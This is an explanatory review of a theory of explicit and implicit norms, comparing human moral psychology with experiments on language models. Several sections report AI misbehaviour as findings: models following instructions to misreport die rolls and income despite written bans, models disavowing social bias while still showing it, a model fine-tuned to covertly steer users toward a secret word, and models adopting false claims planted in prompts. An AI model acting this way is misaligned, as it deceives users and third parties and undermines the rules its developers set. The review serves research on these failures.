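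McHugh's group attribute this to how people learn taboos. According to *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, people repeatedly hear that incest is wrong but rarely discuss why, so they learn the verdict without any reasons. In 2016, for example, a committee of the Scottish Parliament took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults, and its chair reportedly called the idea abhorrent. This would fit the theory of appropriateness well, since a network trained on verdicts without explanations should produce verdicts well but explanations poorly.

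The explanation fits some of the 2023 results better than others. In the Indian sample, 18% of people had no reason for their judgment about incest. The share was higher, at 26%, for the trolley problem in which someone pushes a man off a bridge to save five others, even though that subject is not taboo. Only 11% had no reason for their judgment about Heinz's theft, perhaps because people often argue about when stealing is justified.

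### A missing reason is not a missing rule

People who condemn Julie and Mark can state their norm very well, although Leibo and colleagues say that dumbfounded people rely on "an implicit norm they cannot precisely articulate". In the third study by Royzman and colleagues, 20 students gave "reasons" such as "Incest is fundamentally wrong". The original researchers had counted such remarks as a sign of dumbfounding because they only restate the verdict. But as statements of a norm, they are about as exact as "do not steal", and many countries have a similar law.

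These people can state the rule but lack a justification for it. In the table, the norm against incest belongs with the norm against theft, among those that act through the weights and can be put into words. Leibo and colleagues may still be right that the students felt a conflict between an absorbed norm and a principle they also endorse, such as that harmless and fair acts are permissible. That conflict can arise even if both the norm and the principle can be put into words.

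*A dissociation between moral judgments and justifications* (Hauser et al., 2007) reports a closer example of a norm that people follow without being able to state it. The study collected judgments online about dilemmas in which saving some people means that others die. The judgments fitted the *principle of double effect*, which holds that harm used as a means to an end is worse than harm that is only a foreseen side effect. This pattern varied little with age, education or religion, yet most participants could not give a justification that accounted for their own answers.

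Philosophers have put the principle of double effect into words, but the people who judged in line with it did not have that wording. Whether a norm can be stated therefore always depends on the community. If schools taught the principle to everyone, it could become an explicit norm without changing how anyone judged the cases.

### Which came first, the reason or the judgment?

According to the theory, people often come up with their reasons after they have judged. The network continues the story of Julie and Mark with "That was wrong", and this sentence enters the workspace. When the interviewer asks why, the network continues the text, which now includes the verdict, with a reason that would make sense of that verdict.

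Leibo and colleagues support this with research on split-brain patients, who have had their brain hemispheres disconnected to treat epilepsy. An experimenter can prompt the right hemisphere to start an action while showing the left hemisphere something else. When the experimenter asks the patient to explain the action, the left hemisphere, which controls speech, gives a reason that fits what it saw. The reason is false, but patients are typically confident in it. These studies show that people can sincerely give invented reasons, but not how often people with intact brains do so.

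The dispute with Royzman's group is hard to settle because both orders can produce the same answers. Let $s$ be the story, $j$ the judgment and $r$ the reason. The probability that someone gives a particular judgment together with a particular reason is

$$P(j, r \mid s) = P(j \mid s)\,P(r \mid s, j) = P(r \mid s)\,P(j \mid s, r)$$

The middle expression describes a person who judges first and then finds a reason that suits the judgment, while the one on the right describes a person who starts with the reason and judges in light of it. The two expressions are equal, so a survey that records only who expects harm and who condemns the act cannot show whether the judgment or the reason came first.

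Royzman and colleagues found that students who expected the relationship to suffer were much more likely to disapprove, and that disgust no longer predicted disapproval once the researchers accounted for this expectation. This weakens the case that disgust drives the judgment. But it does not show that the expectation of harm came first, and the researchers accept that some students may have inferred the harm because they already thought the act was wrong. They argue that these beliefs are still sincere, so the people who hold them have reasons for their judgment.

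To find out whether the reasons or the judgment came first, a researcher has to change one and see whether the other changes. The devil's advocate apparently failed to remove the students' belief in harm, so their refusal to change their verdict is weak evidence about what the verdict depended on. Occupying people's attention may work better. Leibo and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Roberto Gutierrez and Roger Giner-Sorolla, in which a distracting mental task removed people's rationalisations but left their moral judgments intact. *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (2023), a preregistered study by another of McHugh's teams, also links distraction to fewer reasons. Both studies fit the view that reasons come after the judgment and take extra effort, but they are not conclusive, because a distracted person may still be acting on a belief she can't express.

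### Models that describe their own habits

Researchers can control what a language model learns far better than what a student learns. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as preferring a gamble to a smaller guaranteed reward. They did not train the models to report on themselves, but the models could describe the behaviour when asked.

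Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these tests on open models with 9 to 32 billion weights. One model learned to take risks with money, another to write insecure code, and others to steer a conversation until the user said a secret word, without saying the word themselves. The researchers then asked questions such as whether the model preferred risk or safety, whether its code was secure, and which word it was steering the user toward. The risk-taking model described itself correctly every time, the coding model 85% of the time, and the word-game models 66% or 56% of the time, depending on the word.

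These models had absorbed a habit from examples and could then name it, so a model that learns without a stated rule can sometimes still supply one. But their answers were closer to labels than to rules. "I prefer risk" does not specify how large a prize has to be before a gamble is worth taking. People have similar trouble with many implicit norms. Nearly everyone can say "don't stand too close" or "leave a decent tip", but it is harder to say how close or how much. A stricter test would train a model to accept gambles only above a certain ratio of prize to guaranteed payment, and then ask it for the ratio.

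The change that produced these self-descriptions was remarkably small. Bozoukov and colleagues used an adapter in a single layer of the network. If $W$ is the layer's original weights and $x$ its input, the output becomes

$$h = Wx + \alpha\,b\,(a^{\top}x)$$

Training adjusts only the two lists of numbers $a$ and $b$, while $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. Since $a^{\top}x$ is a single number, the adapter can push the output only along the direction $b$, by varying amounts. The researchers then replaced the adapter with a *steering vector*, one fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activity. They had trained this vector only to make the answers in the training examples more likely, but with it the model produced at least as many correct self-descriptions as with the adapter.

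This suggests that a model could describe its own preference for risk correctly without observing its choices. A constant push towards risk may make it more likely both to choose the gamble and to answer "risk" when asked what it prefers. The vectors for risk and for insecure code had almost nothing in common, and applying one model's vector in the other's test gave correct descriptions only 10% to 22% of the time. Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that the models may be adopting a separate persona for each task, with no general awareness of themselves.

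### Saying one thing and doing another

Other models describe themselves less accurately. Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues reported in 2025 that models that disavow social bias when asked about it still show stereotypes in word-association tasks. The models had apparently absorbed a norm for talking about prejudice but no matching norm for tasks that do not mention it.

Prediction from context can explain this without assuming that the model is hiding anything. A direct question about prejudice resembles many conversations in which developers rewarded a model for rejecting prejudice. A request to match names with words looks like a different kind of task, where associations from pre-training may determine the answer. The same weights can hold both patterns. The students who stopped telling the interviewer about harm may also have been following a conversational norm, which would explain why their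 answers were a poor guide to what they thought about incest.

An interview can measure what a person or model considers appropriate to say about a norm, which may differ from the norm they have absorbed. Researchers who want to know what a model has absorbed need to observe its choices in situations where the purpose of the test is not obvious.

### Does the description guide the act?

Even a correct self-description may not have influenced the behaviour it describes. When the risk-taking model chooses a gamble with nothing in its context about its taste for risk, it cannot be following a description of that taste. The trained weights produce the choice in one conversation and the description in another.

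The description may nevertheless depend on the tendency it describes. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports experiments in which models learned to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Each predicted its own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data could predict it, and when the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. This is evidence that a model can have some access to its own tendencies that outsiders lack. However, the tendency affects the description, and not the reverse.

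Once a model has written a description of itself, that description can begin to guide its behaviour, because it becomes part of the context for the next choice. Leibo and colleagues expect that people who talk like a certain kind of person also become more likely to continue that way. Researchers should therefore ask for self-descriptions in a separate conversation from the choices they want to explain. To test whether a description can guide choices, they could put an altered version in the prompt, such as a statement that the model prefers safety, and see whether the model chooses differently. A change would show that the statement affects choices when it is in the prompt, but not that it affected them before it was added.

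Researchers could also measure how fully a model describes a norm it has absorbed. They could ask the fine-tuned model to write the rule it follows, give that rule to a copy without the fine-tuning, and compare the two models' decisions on new cases. Robert Mathews and colleagues used a similar method with people who had learned an artificial grammar. If the two models agreed on ordinary cases but not on borderline ones, the fine-tuned model would have described the norm's general direction but not its exact limits.

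## When a written rule and an absorbed norm conflict, which prevails?

On some roads the speed limit is 65 miles an hour and nearly everyone drives at 75. Leibo and colleagues use such a road as an example of a conflict between an explicit norm and an implicit one, and they think the implicit norm usually prevails in such conflicts. Experiments on language models don't show this pattern. A sentence in the prompt often overrides what a model absorbed in training, although developers can train a model to give such sentences less weight.

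In the theory, the driver has no fixed ranking of the two norms. The legal limit and the custom of the road are both reasons for acting, and her network combines them each time it predicts what she does next. She drives at 65 one day because she thinks of herself as law-abiding, and speeds up to 75 the next because she is late or someone honks at her. The example is imperfect because a passenger could easily tell her that "everyone does 75 here", so the local norm may have a shared wording after all.

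Leibo and colleagues expect implicit norms to prevail because argument hardly affects them. Someone may feel obliged to give money to poor people in a distant country, then reflect that much richer people give nothing and decide she has no obligation. In their terms, the second thought has *neutralised* the first. They think implicit norms are much less likely to be neutralised, and cite people who keep to a moral judgement after running out of reasons for it.

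This is a good reason to expect absorbed norms to last, but it does not show that they are stronger. If nobody thinks of an excuse, the written rule is still in the workspace and has its full effect. The formula for the action also gives the weights no priority over the text. The claim that implicit norms prevail is therefore a prediction about how people's networks have been trained, and it could be false for some people, rules or models.

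### Private and public conduct

In the 2024 version of the theory, implicit norms override explicit ones only when people act in private. In public, people also consider which norm others will enforce, and how severely. For example, a new law against discriminatory speech could stop people from making remarks that their friends would have accepted.

The 2026 paper omits this limit in its passage on precedence, where Leibo and colleagues write that implicit norms "appear to take precedence over explicit norms", whoever is watching. They may have shortened the argument, since sanctions are central to the rest of the paper. But the claim is hard to defend without the limit, because drivers who habitually drive at 75 slow down when they see a police car.

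Even the narrower claim does not settle how fast someone will drive, because driving is public and both norms are enforced. The police may fine a driver for going 75, and other drivers may honk if she keeps to 65. According to the 2024 version, people in this position generally follow whichever norm seems more likely to spare them disapproval. Her choice would then depend on how often she sees police cars and how much she minds the honking, rather than on which norm she has absorbed.

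### The evidence cited for precedence

In the 2026 paper, Leibo and colleagues also support the claim with evidence from language models. They cite two studies and write that changing a model's weights is "a much more robust way to achieve a desired behavior than simply prompting". This is a somewhat different claim, because it compares two ways of producing the same behaviour and doesn't address which prevails when the prompt and the weights favour different behaviours.

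Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on answers that contractors wrote, then trained it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters preferred the result to ordinary GPT-3 85% of the time. They still preferred it 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a prompt containing examples of good answers. Training therefore worked better than prompting, but both had the same aim, so the comparison does not show which would prevail if they conflicted.

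In another test, which came closer to a conflict, Ouyang and colleagues had the models continue passages of text, many of them offensive. When the prompt asked for respectful language, the fine-tuned model wrote less toxic text than GPT-3. With no such request, human raters found the two about equally toxic, and when the prompt asked for toxic language, the fine-tuned model was much more toxic than GPT-3. Training had made the model better at following the prompt without giving it much of a norm against toxic language.

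The other study, *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), is about cheating. People earned 1 cent for reporting that a die had landed on one, 2 cents for a two, and so on. Each person wrote instructions for an agent that would make the reports. When the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of such instructions in this task and a similar one about tax, although refusing cost them money.

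The people behaved roughly as the theory predicts, since most of them kept to a norm of honesty when someone asked them in writing to break it. The models did not, although their developers claim to value honesty. However, a request from one person is not an explicit norm, so the researchers came closer to testing one when they added a written rule against cheating. They tried three wordings:

- a general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness and integrity
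- a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest
- an outright ban on misreporting die rolls under any circumstances.

Each instruction appeared either in the *system message*, where developers usually put standing instructions, or at the end of the user's request. GPT-4 mostly refused to cheat in all six cases. For the other three models, cheating remained the most common response in every case except the one with the ban at the end of the request.

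In the tax task, people reported their earnings, and 35% of what they declared went to the Red Cross. The models complied with about 60% of requests to declare nothing, compared with about 95% of requests to cheat fully on the die rolls. The ban at the end of the request again worked best, while a specific reminder in the system message had no detectable effect.

In all these tests, the request to cheat and the rule against it were both in the prompt. Köbis and colleagues show that a written rule can fail, and that its wording and position matter. They did not fine-tune any of the models, so their results cannot show that training would have been more robust. The models are also old, and newer ones might respond differently.

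### False statements about customs

In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) gave models false statements about customs in particular countries, so that the prompt conflicted with what the models had learned in training. They had another model write 9,261 scenarios based on the Cultural Atlas, an online guide to the customs of 75 countries. In one scenario, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the question is what the host should do. According to the guide, Indonesians do not open presents immediately. Some prompts named the country and stated this custom, while others named the country and stated the opposite.

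The researchers tested versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen with 8, 12 and 27 billion weights. Two other models, which did not see any false statement, judged whether the advice fitted the documented custom. They agreed with human raters about 86% of the time. The table shows how often the advice fitted the custom.

| Information added to the scenario | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7% | 40.4% | 51.9% |
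| Country | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
| Country and true custom | 92.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Country and false custom | 17.6% | 16.2% | 42.9% |

All three models did worse with the false custom in the prompt than when they did not know which country the scenario was about. When they had to choose between two answers, they picked the right one 36%, 29% and 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Ignorance was not the main problem, because the models often dropped correct advice that they had given when they knew only the country. After reading the false statement, Llama still gave that advice in 26% of cases, Gemma in 24% and Qwen in 52%.

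Among the models' answers that did not fit the real custom, more than 80% followed the false custom in the prompt without reservation, and only 5% of Llama's, 8% of Gemma's and 14% of Qwen's expressed any doubt. For example, Llama normally answered that declining a second helping is polite in Sweden, but when the prompt contained the opposite claim, it answered that declining is impolite.

When the models gave the right advice despite the false statement, Qwen usually corrected the statement and Llama usually ignored it. Words such as "incorrect" and "misconception" appeared in 80% of these answers from Qwen, 23% from Gemma and 4% from Llama.

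These results are only indirect evidence about which kind of norm prevails. A model's knowledge of Swedish manners is knowledge of other people's norms, and the false statement is a claim about those norms, not a rule that the model has to obey. A model may also reasonably treat the statement as a condition of the exercise, as Qwen often did. In 12 of 15 answers that Arif and colleagues read closely, Qwen attributed the false custom to the prompt, and in five it also described the real custom before deferring to the prompt.

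Another comparison comes closer to testing a written norm against a habit. When the prompt didn't name a country, the models tended to recommend the manners of English-speaking professionals, such as arriving on time and using first names. The researchers looked at scenarios from other countries where the real custom conflicted with this default. When the prompt stated the custom without naming the country, the models followed it in 61% to 67% of cases. When the prompt also named the country, which would make the custom more credible, they followed it in 88% to 92%.

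### Authority and position

Arif and colleagues next kept the wording of the false custom and changed how the prompt presented it. When the prompt gave no source, Llama, Gemma and Qwen gave the right advice in 18%, 15% and 48% of a smaller set of scenarios. The figures fell to between 5% and 8% when the prompt attributed the statement to a guide to local customs. They rose to 31%, 45% and 86% when it presented the statement as hearsay, and to 43%, 60% and 91% when the user expressed doubt about the statement.

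This supports part of the reasoning behind the precedence claim. A single sentence can neutralise a written norm, much as the thought of richer people neutralised the duty to give to charity, but another can strengthen one, as the mention of a guide did. People likewise may take a notice from the fire brigade more seriously than one from a neighbour.

The position of the statement mattered too. Putting the false custom before the name of the country, instead of after it, raised the share of right answers by 21 to 33 percentage points. In the cheating experiment, the ban also worked best at the end of the prompt, but the researchers had also moved it from the developer's message to the user's. If later text generally has more influence, the order of the workspace will affect how strong a remembered rule appears. The 2024 version puts remembered rules first, which may make them weaker than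 if people recalled them just before acting.

### What happens inside the models

A false statement might prevent a model from using what it learned about a country in training, or it might merely outweigh that information. To find out which, Arif and colleagues left the false custom in the prompt but blocked the answer from drawing on those words through *attention*, the operation a transformer uses to take information from earlier words when it produces the next one.

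The share of right answers rose from 18% to 58% for Llama and from 14% to 67% for Gemma. The higher figures are almost the same as when the prompt contained no statement about customs. In scenarios where the model had given the right advice knowing only the country, the share rose from 26% to 89% for Llama and from 18% to 86% for Gemma. Qwen's design did not allow this method, so the researchers instead replaced the model's internal record of the statement with an average taken from the rest of the scenario. This raised Qwen's share of right answers from 53% to 93% in the scenarios it had answered correctly from the country alone.

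The model therefore still had the knowledge in its weights, but the false statement had overridden it. Cutting the answer off from the statement worked like a virtual lesion.

A few layers in each model carried much of the statement's influence. Blocking attention to the statement in four of Llama's 32 layers had 73% as much effect as blocking it in all 32, and the corresponding figure for six of Gemma's 48 layers was 86%. The models took in true and false customs at the same depth, so they did not seem to check whether a statement was true before using it.

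Even so, their internal activity showed some sign of a conflict. Arif and colleagues measured the difference between how each model combined a country with a true custom and with a false one. This difference predicted fairly well whether Qwen would resist the false custom, but for Llama and Gemma it predicted little better than chance.

### Training a model to resist

Changing a model's weights is not always more robust than prompting it. Arif and colleagues fine-tuned each model on scenarios from 67 countries, with the country in the prompt and the right advice as the answer. When given only the country, the models then gave better advice than before, by 5 to 12 percentage points, but they resisted false customs less often.

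The researchers then trained other copies on a wider set of examples, including prompts with true and false customs. When the custom was false, the example answer corrected it before giving advice. The table shows how often the models gave the right advice despite a false custom, in new scenarios from the same countries.

| Training | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 17.3% | 16.8% | 40.8% |
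| Advice for named countries | 5.7% | 4.0% | 15.3% |
| The same, plus prompts with true and false customs | 85.4% | 87.6% | 92.4% |

The improvement was just as large for eight countries left out of the training data. The models had therefore learned something general about when to trust a statement, not just more facts about particular places. True and false customs also became much easier to tell apart from the models' internal activity.

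It is less clear why the first kind of training made the models easier to mislead. Arif and colleagues suggest that this training taught the models to follow whatever the prompt states, but the training prompts stated no customs. Perhaps the models learned to give one confident recommendation based on whatever detail seemed most relevant, and a stated custom is usually the most relevant detail. The researchers could test this by repeating the training with equally accurate but more hesitant answers.

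The training that made the models more resistant also made them follow true customs in the prompt about 5 to 7 percentage points less often. They were also less likely to carry out a genuine request from a person in the scenario. Training a model to distrust what it reads may therefore lead it to contradict users who describe their own country correctly.

Both kinds of training changed the same weights, but one made the model more likely to follow a prompt that conflicted with a norm, and the other made it less likely. Training a model in a norm is not enough by itself to make it keep to that norm when it reads contrary text. The model also has to learn how much to trust such text, and the training used by Ouyang and colleagues had taught GPT-3 to follow instructions more closely, including harmful ones. A prompt could also prevail in the inoculation experiments, where some later prompts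 brought back hostile behaviour that had become much rarer after training.

### Why neither side always wins

The odds measure introduced earlier shows how the result of a conflict depends on both the habit and the rule. Suppose a model shows a certain behaviour with probability $h$ when there is no rule against it, and a rule divides the odds of that behaviour by $f$. The odds with the rule are

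$$\frac{h}{1-h} \times \frac{1}{f}$$

The rule makes the behaviour less likely than not only if these odds are below 1, which means that

$$h < \frac{f}{1+f}$$

If $f$ is 81, as in the forbidden apple example, the limit is 81/82, or about 98.8%. The rule will reverse a habit the model shows 95% of the time, but not one it shows 99% of the time.

The next table applies the formula to the experiments. The figures for the two bans come from statistical estimates by Köbis and colleagues, covering all four models together, with the ban at the end of the request. The figures for false customs compare answers with and without the false statement, given the country.

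| Text added to the prompt | Divides the odds by about | Cannot reverse a tendency above about |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on misreporting die rolls | 120 | 99% |
| Ban on misreporting income | 17 | 94% |
| False custom, Gemma | 8.9 | 90% |
| False custom, Llama | 6.5 | 87% |
| False custom, Qwen | 3.9 | 80% |

The false customs had much smaller effects than the bans, but they still prevailed because the models' tendency to give the right advice was already weak. When given only the country, Qwen gave the right advice 74.5% of the time, and it would have needed 80% for that tendency to prevail over a statement of this strength.

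The ban on misreporting income also had a much smaller effect than the ban on misreporting die rolls, but the final rate of cheating could be lower. If models misreport die rolls 95% of the time without a ban, dividing the odds by 120 lowers the rate to about 14%. If they misreport income 60% of the time, dividing the odds by 17 lowers it to about 8%. These rates are calculated from averages, and the researchers did not observe them directly.

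The figures for customs are especially rough because they combine many scenarios in which the models' confidence varied. In a single scenario, the effect of a false statement was probably larger than these averages. To find the exact limit for one norm, a researcher would have to run the same scenario many times, with and without the rule, on models trained to show the habit at different rates.

None of these experiments tested whether a model would recall a written rule, because the researchers had already put the rule in the prompt. The theory predicts that explicit norms are weakest when they have to be recalled. A person who follows a rule whenever she thinks of it can still act out of habit most of the time.

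Suppose the driver does 75 on 90% of the trips when she does not think about the speed limit, and on 10% of those when she does. If she thinks of it on one trip in four, she drives at 75 on

$$0.75 \times 0.90 + 0.25 \times 0.10 = 0.70$$

or 70% of her trips. An observer might conclude that the local custom is stronger than the law, although the law divides her odds of speeding by 81 each time she remembers it. More signs along the road could slow her down without making the law any more persuasive.

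## Can an unwritten norm be learned without retraining?

A new employee may learn within a week that nobody in her office eats lunch at a desk. The handbook doesn't mention this norm and her last office didn't have it, but she has seen the looks a colleague got for breaking it. A chatbot that joins a group may likewise meet a norm that isn't in its prompt. Its weights don't change while it takes part, so it has to infer the norm from how the group behaves. Strong recent models can sometimes do this, but small models mostly fail. Even the strong models learn much more from being sanctioned themselves than from seeing others sanctioned.

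### What a newcomer has to work out

Leibo and colleagues conjecture that newcomers to a population will adopt its existing norms by observing sanctions. In their theory, the employee stores the looks in the office as a memory like any other. When she picks up her sandwich, she retrieves the memory, and her network then gives a lower probability to eating at her desk. Nobody has put the norm into words, but it acts through her context, as examples of tactful refusals in a chatbot's prompt do.

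Their definition of sensitivity to sanctions describes this last step. In slightly simplified notation, a person is sensitive to a sanction $s$ against an action $a$ in a situation $c$ if

$$p(a \mid c, M \cup \{(\tilde a, s)\}) < p(a \mid c, M)$$

where $M$ is what she remembers and $(\tilde a, s)$ is an added memory of someone doing $\tilde a$ and meeting with $s$. The action $\tilde a$ does not have to be identical to $a$. It only has to mean nearly the same to her network, in the sense that swapping one description for the other hardly changes what the network predicts. The weights therefore determine whether a memory of a colleague's noodles affects what she does with a sandwich.

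The definition assumes that a newcomer already knows which action the sanction was for. If the colleague was eating fish at her desk while talking on the phone, the looks could have been about the fish, eating at her desk, or the phone call.

Leibo and colleagues contrast sanctions with reinforcement learning rewards, which change the behaviour of whoever receives them. Because a sanction is information, it should also teach people who only see or hear about it. Researchers can test this on language models by checking whether a model learns a norm from disapproval directed at someone else.

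### Why not train every norm into the model?

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist at Johns Hopkins University, wants AI developers to aim for models that can learn norms on the spot. In her 2025 talk *Alignment is social*, she criticised the idea that developers can extract people's preferences, or take them from a document such as a constitution, and build them into a model. According to Hadfield, groups coordinate on shared judgments of what is acceptable, and these judgments shape what people think. A static document is not enough, because the judgments keep changing.

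She, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell call this ability *normative competence* in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A system has it if it can detect a sanction, attribute it to the behaviour that provoked it, and adjust what it does next. The definition of sensitivity takes the attribution step for granted.

In *Reading the Room* (2026), Wynn, Satija, Hadfield and colleagues add that norms are too numerous to list, because a community classifies almost everything its members do as acceptable or not. Norms also differ between groups and can shift within a single series of meetings. Many are what Hadfield and others call "silly rules", such as dress codes, which people enforce although nothing practical depends on them. Someone who breaks a norm often learns little from the sanction, since others may just fall silent or leave them out.

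This argument is strong for local norms, since no training set can contain the lunch habits of an office that opened last month, and nobody can put them in a prompt until someone has worked them out. It is weaker as an argument against training values into a model, because a system that adopted whatever its group enforced would learn to bully people in a group that rewarded bullying. The essay objects only to relying on trained values alone.

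### A group that refuses to answer

Wynn and colleagues tested normative competence by making help depend on a secret norm. Three language models discussed difficult multiple-choice questions. Two copies of GPT-5 nano knew the norm and always followed it, but the newcomer, a version of Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights, did not know it. If the newcomer's last message followed the norm, the other two shared their answers and reasoning, which helped it get more questions right. Otherwise, they sent only an unhelpful reply such as "No response."

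The 48 norms included putting a star symbol in every message, opening with the invented word "gramblix", writing "drendal" instead of "and", and staying under 30 words. The newcomer could not have learned from its training data that this group enforced any of them. It met the group across 50 questions, each with three rounds of discussion, mostly watching at first and then taking part more and more often.

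In the simplest version, the newcomer's prompt contained a record of its last ten discussions. The newcomer still rarely followed the norm, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. Even a Claude Sonnet model largely failed to follow the norms with only this record.

The result seems to count against the conjecture, but the newcomer had little reason to suspect a norm. Its instructions, which did not mention norms, were to find constructive ways to restart the conversation if others avoided it. The background agents never broke the norm, so the newcomer never saw them sanction anyone else. It had to learn from their compliance and from being rejected itself.

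Wynn and colleagues then added a *normative module*, a second model that edits the newcomer's draft before it goes out. They built four kinds:

- Direct Edit reads past discussions and rewrites the draft to match them, without stating a rule.
- Infer + Edit first writes a description of the norm and then edits the draft to fit it.
- Contrastive compares messages that the group accepted with messages it rejected.
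- Theory of Mind keeps notes on what each of the other agents seems to believe and enforce.

The modules made the newcomer follow the norms much more often, though the results depended heavily on which model did the editing. On average, the newcomer complied 69% of the time with Gemma 4 31B in the module, 36% with Qwen3 8B and 35% with GPT-5 nano. Part of the improvement may have come from the modules' instructions. Three of the four kinds included an explicit statement that the group had a hidden norm, and Direct Edit included an instruction to match the group's way of communicating. A fairer comparison would add one sentence about possible unstated norms to the memory-only newcomer's prompt.

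Direct Edit did best, averaging 61% compliance, although it never puts the norm into words. Infer + Edit complied 63% of the time with Gemma 4 but only 12% with GPT-5 nano and 6% with Qwen. Wynn and colleagues suggest that mistakes in describing the norm carry over into the editing. A weaker model can therefore do better by imitating cases than by trying to turn them into a rule.

Compliance averaged 61% for norms that needed only one small insertion, 32% for norms about the whole message, and 17% for norms that required a word to appear an exact number of times. A model may have learned that it must use "true" exactly twice and still miscount, so not all of these failures are failures to learn the norm. But complexity doesn't explain every difference. Qwen with Direct Edit opened with "gramblix" 62% of the time when the group required it, but with "zorbax" only 2% of the time when the group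 required that instead, though the two norms are equally complicated.

### Copying habits that nobody enforces

In another experiment, Wynn and colleagues gave individual background agents habits that had nothing to do with the norm. One group required a lightning symbol, but its members also had habits such as using a star symbol or the words "side" and "velmish". The module correctly identified the lightning symbol as required, but described the other three as required too. In general, the better a module and its model followed the true norm, the more of the irrelevant habits they copied. The modules that gave the most weight to sanctions copied somewhat fewer.

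Copying everything can be a sensible strategy when it has no downside. Suppose a newcomer has noticed four features and knows that the group enforces exactly one. A message with all four is certain to pass. She could find out which one matters with two messages, first including only two of the features to see whether the group answers, then testing one of the two still in question. But the group may reject each message. Direct Edit also had instructions to match the group's way of communicating, which partly explain its copying.

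The researchers therefore made copying a disadvantage by limiting the newcomer's messages to 200 words and giving the background agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a fourteen-line sonnet. Both the newcomer and its module were told about the limit. Accuracy and compliance fell steeply for nearly all the modules and models, and with Gemma 4 31B, the best model, both fell by more than half. The newcomers apparently kept copying and ran out of room for the norm and the answer.

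Young children also copy pointless actions, and psychologists think they often do so because they take the actions to be norms. But a 2016 study by Stefanie Keupp and colleagues found that preschoolers copied fewer such actions when copying meant a material loss. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models imitate without working out what the group enforces. Their conclusion fits these modules, but the study used one newcomer, one set of questions and norms about the surface of text, and the editing models were fairly small.

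### Breaking the mood in a group chat

Jacniacki and Bilski (2026) got better results in *SCENE* with norms from ordinary life. They placed a model in a simulated group chat with three or four characters played by another model, Gemini 3 Flash. The characters followed a norm the tested model did not know about. In one chat, students had just received their exam results, and the norm was to answer bad news with a dark joke instead of sympathy. The tested model could send a message, react to one or stay silent. If it broke the norm, the characters showed disapproval.

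The researchers ran 1,000 short chats with each of six models. They counted a *repair* when a model apologised, retracted its message, changed its tone or otherwise backed down within three turns of a sanction. The last column of the table shows whether a model behaved better after seeing more examples of the norm.

| Model | Sanctions followed by a repair | Correlation between examples seen and later breaches |
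|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.3% | −0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.7% | −0.24 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.9% | −0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 65.7% | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.3% | −0.02 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 57.6% | 0.01 |

Models repaired the breach 80% of the time after a direct complaint but only 61% after mockery. They may not have recognized a parody of their message as criticism. The comparison is rough, because the characters' disapproval took the form the researchers had planned in only 72% of the chats with a breach.

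A repair can also be an empty apology, so the correlations are better evidence of learning. For each chat in which the model broke the norm, Jacniacki and Bilski counted how many times the characters had demonstrated the norm before the first breach. They compared this with

$$Y = \frac{\text{breaches after the first}}{\text{all the model's actions after the first breach}}$$

If a model uses the demonstrations, $Y$ should be lower in chats with more of them, so the correlation should be negative. It was clearly negative only for the two frontier models. For the other four, it was too close to zero to distinguish from chance.

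This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the frontier models learned from the demonstrations. A model that finds a norm easy to follow will tend to first break it late, after many demonstrations, and seldom break it again, which would produce a negative correlation without any learning. Some scenarios showed the model an example before its first chance to break the norm and others didn't, so comparing those two groups would be a cleaner test.

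The study also tested pairs of opposite norms, which showed how strongly the models' absorbed habits affected them. The models complied 99% of the time when the group used first names and a casual tone, but only 64% when it used formal address. All six models had this bias. They also complied more often with norms that called for written replies rather than simple reactions, and for long answers rather than short ones. The habits didn't always prevail, although some messages may have complied with the formal norm only because they didn't address anyone by name.

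### Why the two studies disagree

A model that has read thousands of group chats already knows that some groups joke about bad news and some use titles, so in *SCENE* it only has to recognise which kind of group it has joined. The newcomer in *Reading the Room* could not have learned from earlier reading that messages must begin with "gramblix". The model in *SCENE* also received more informative feedback, because even a mocking reply reveals more than "No response." *SCENE* counted backing down as a success, while *Reading the Room* required exact compliance.

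Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *NormGym*, another study that Hadfield co-wrote, that strong models also have trouble with arbitrary norms. They put a newcomer on a grid representing a place such as a café, where it had to do something like order at the counter and then leave. Five to nine other agents went about their own tasks. The community had one of 50 invented norms, such as using only a certain door, alternating moves with pauses, or queuing in a zigzag. Whenever anyone broke the norm, a red X marked the offender for everyone to see. At least one agent besides the newcomer broke it in every run.

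The newcomer knew there was a norm to find. It wrote down a guess and updated it over 200 steps. The researchers then stopped the updates, gave the newcomer its final guess in new situations, and counted a success only if the newcomer finished its task without ever breaking the norm.

Claude Opus 5 succeeded 55% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24%, while none of the smaller open models exceeded 4%. Gemini's result is the most useful for comparing the studies, because the same model had made repairs after 80% of sanctions in the group chats. Evidently, a model can react well to disapproval in a familiar setting and still fail to discover an unfamiliar norm.

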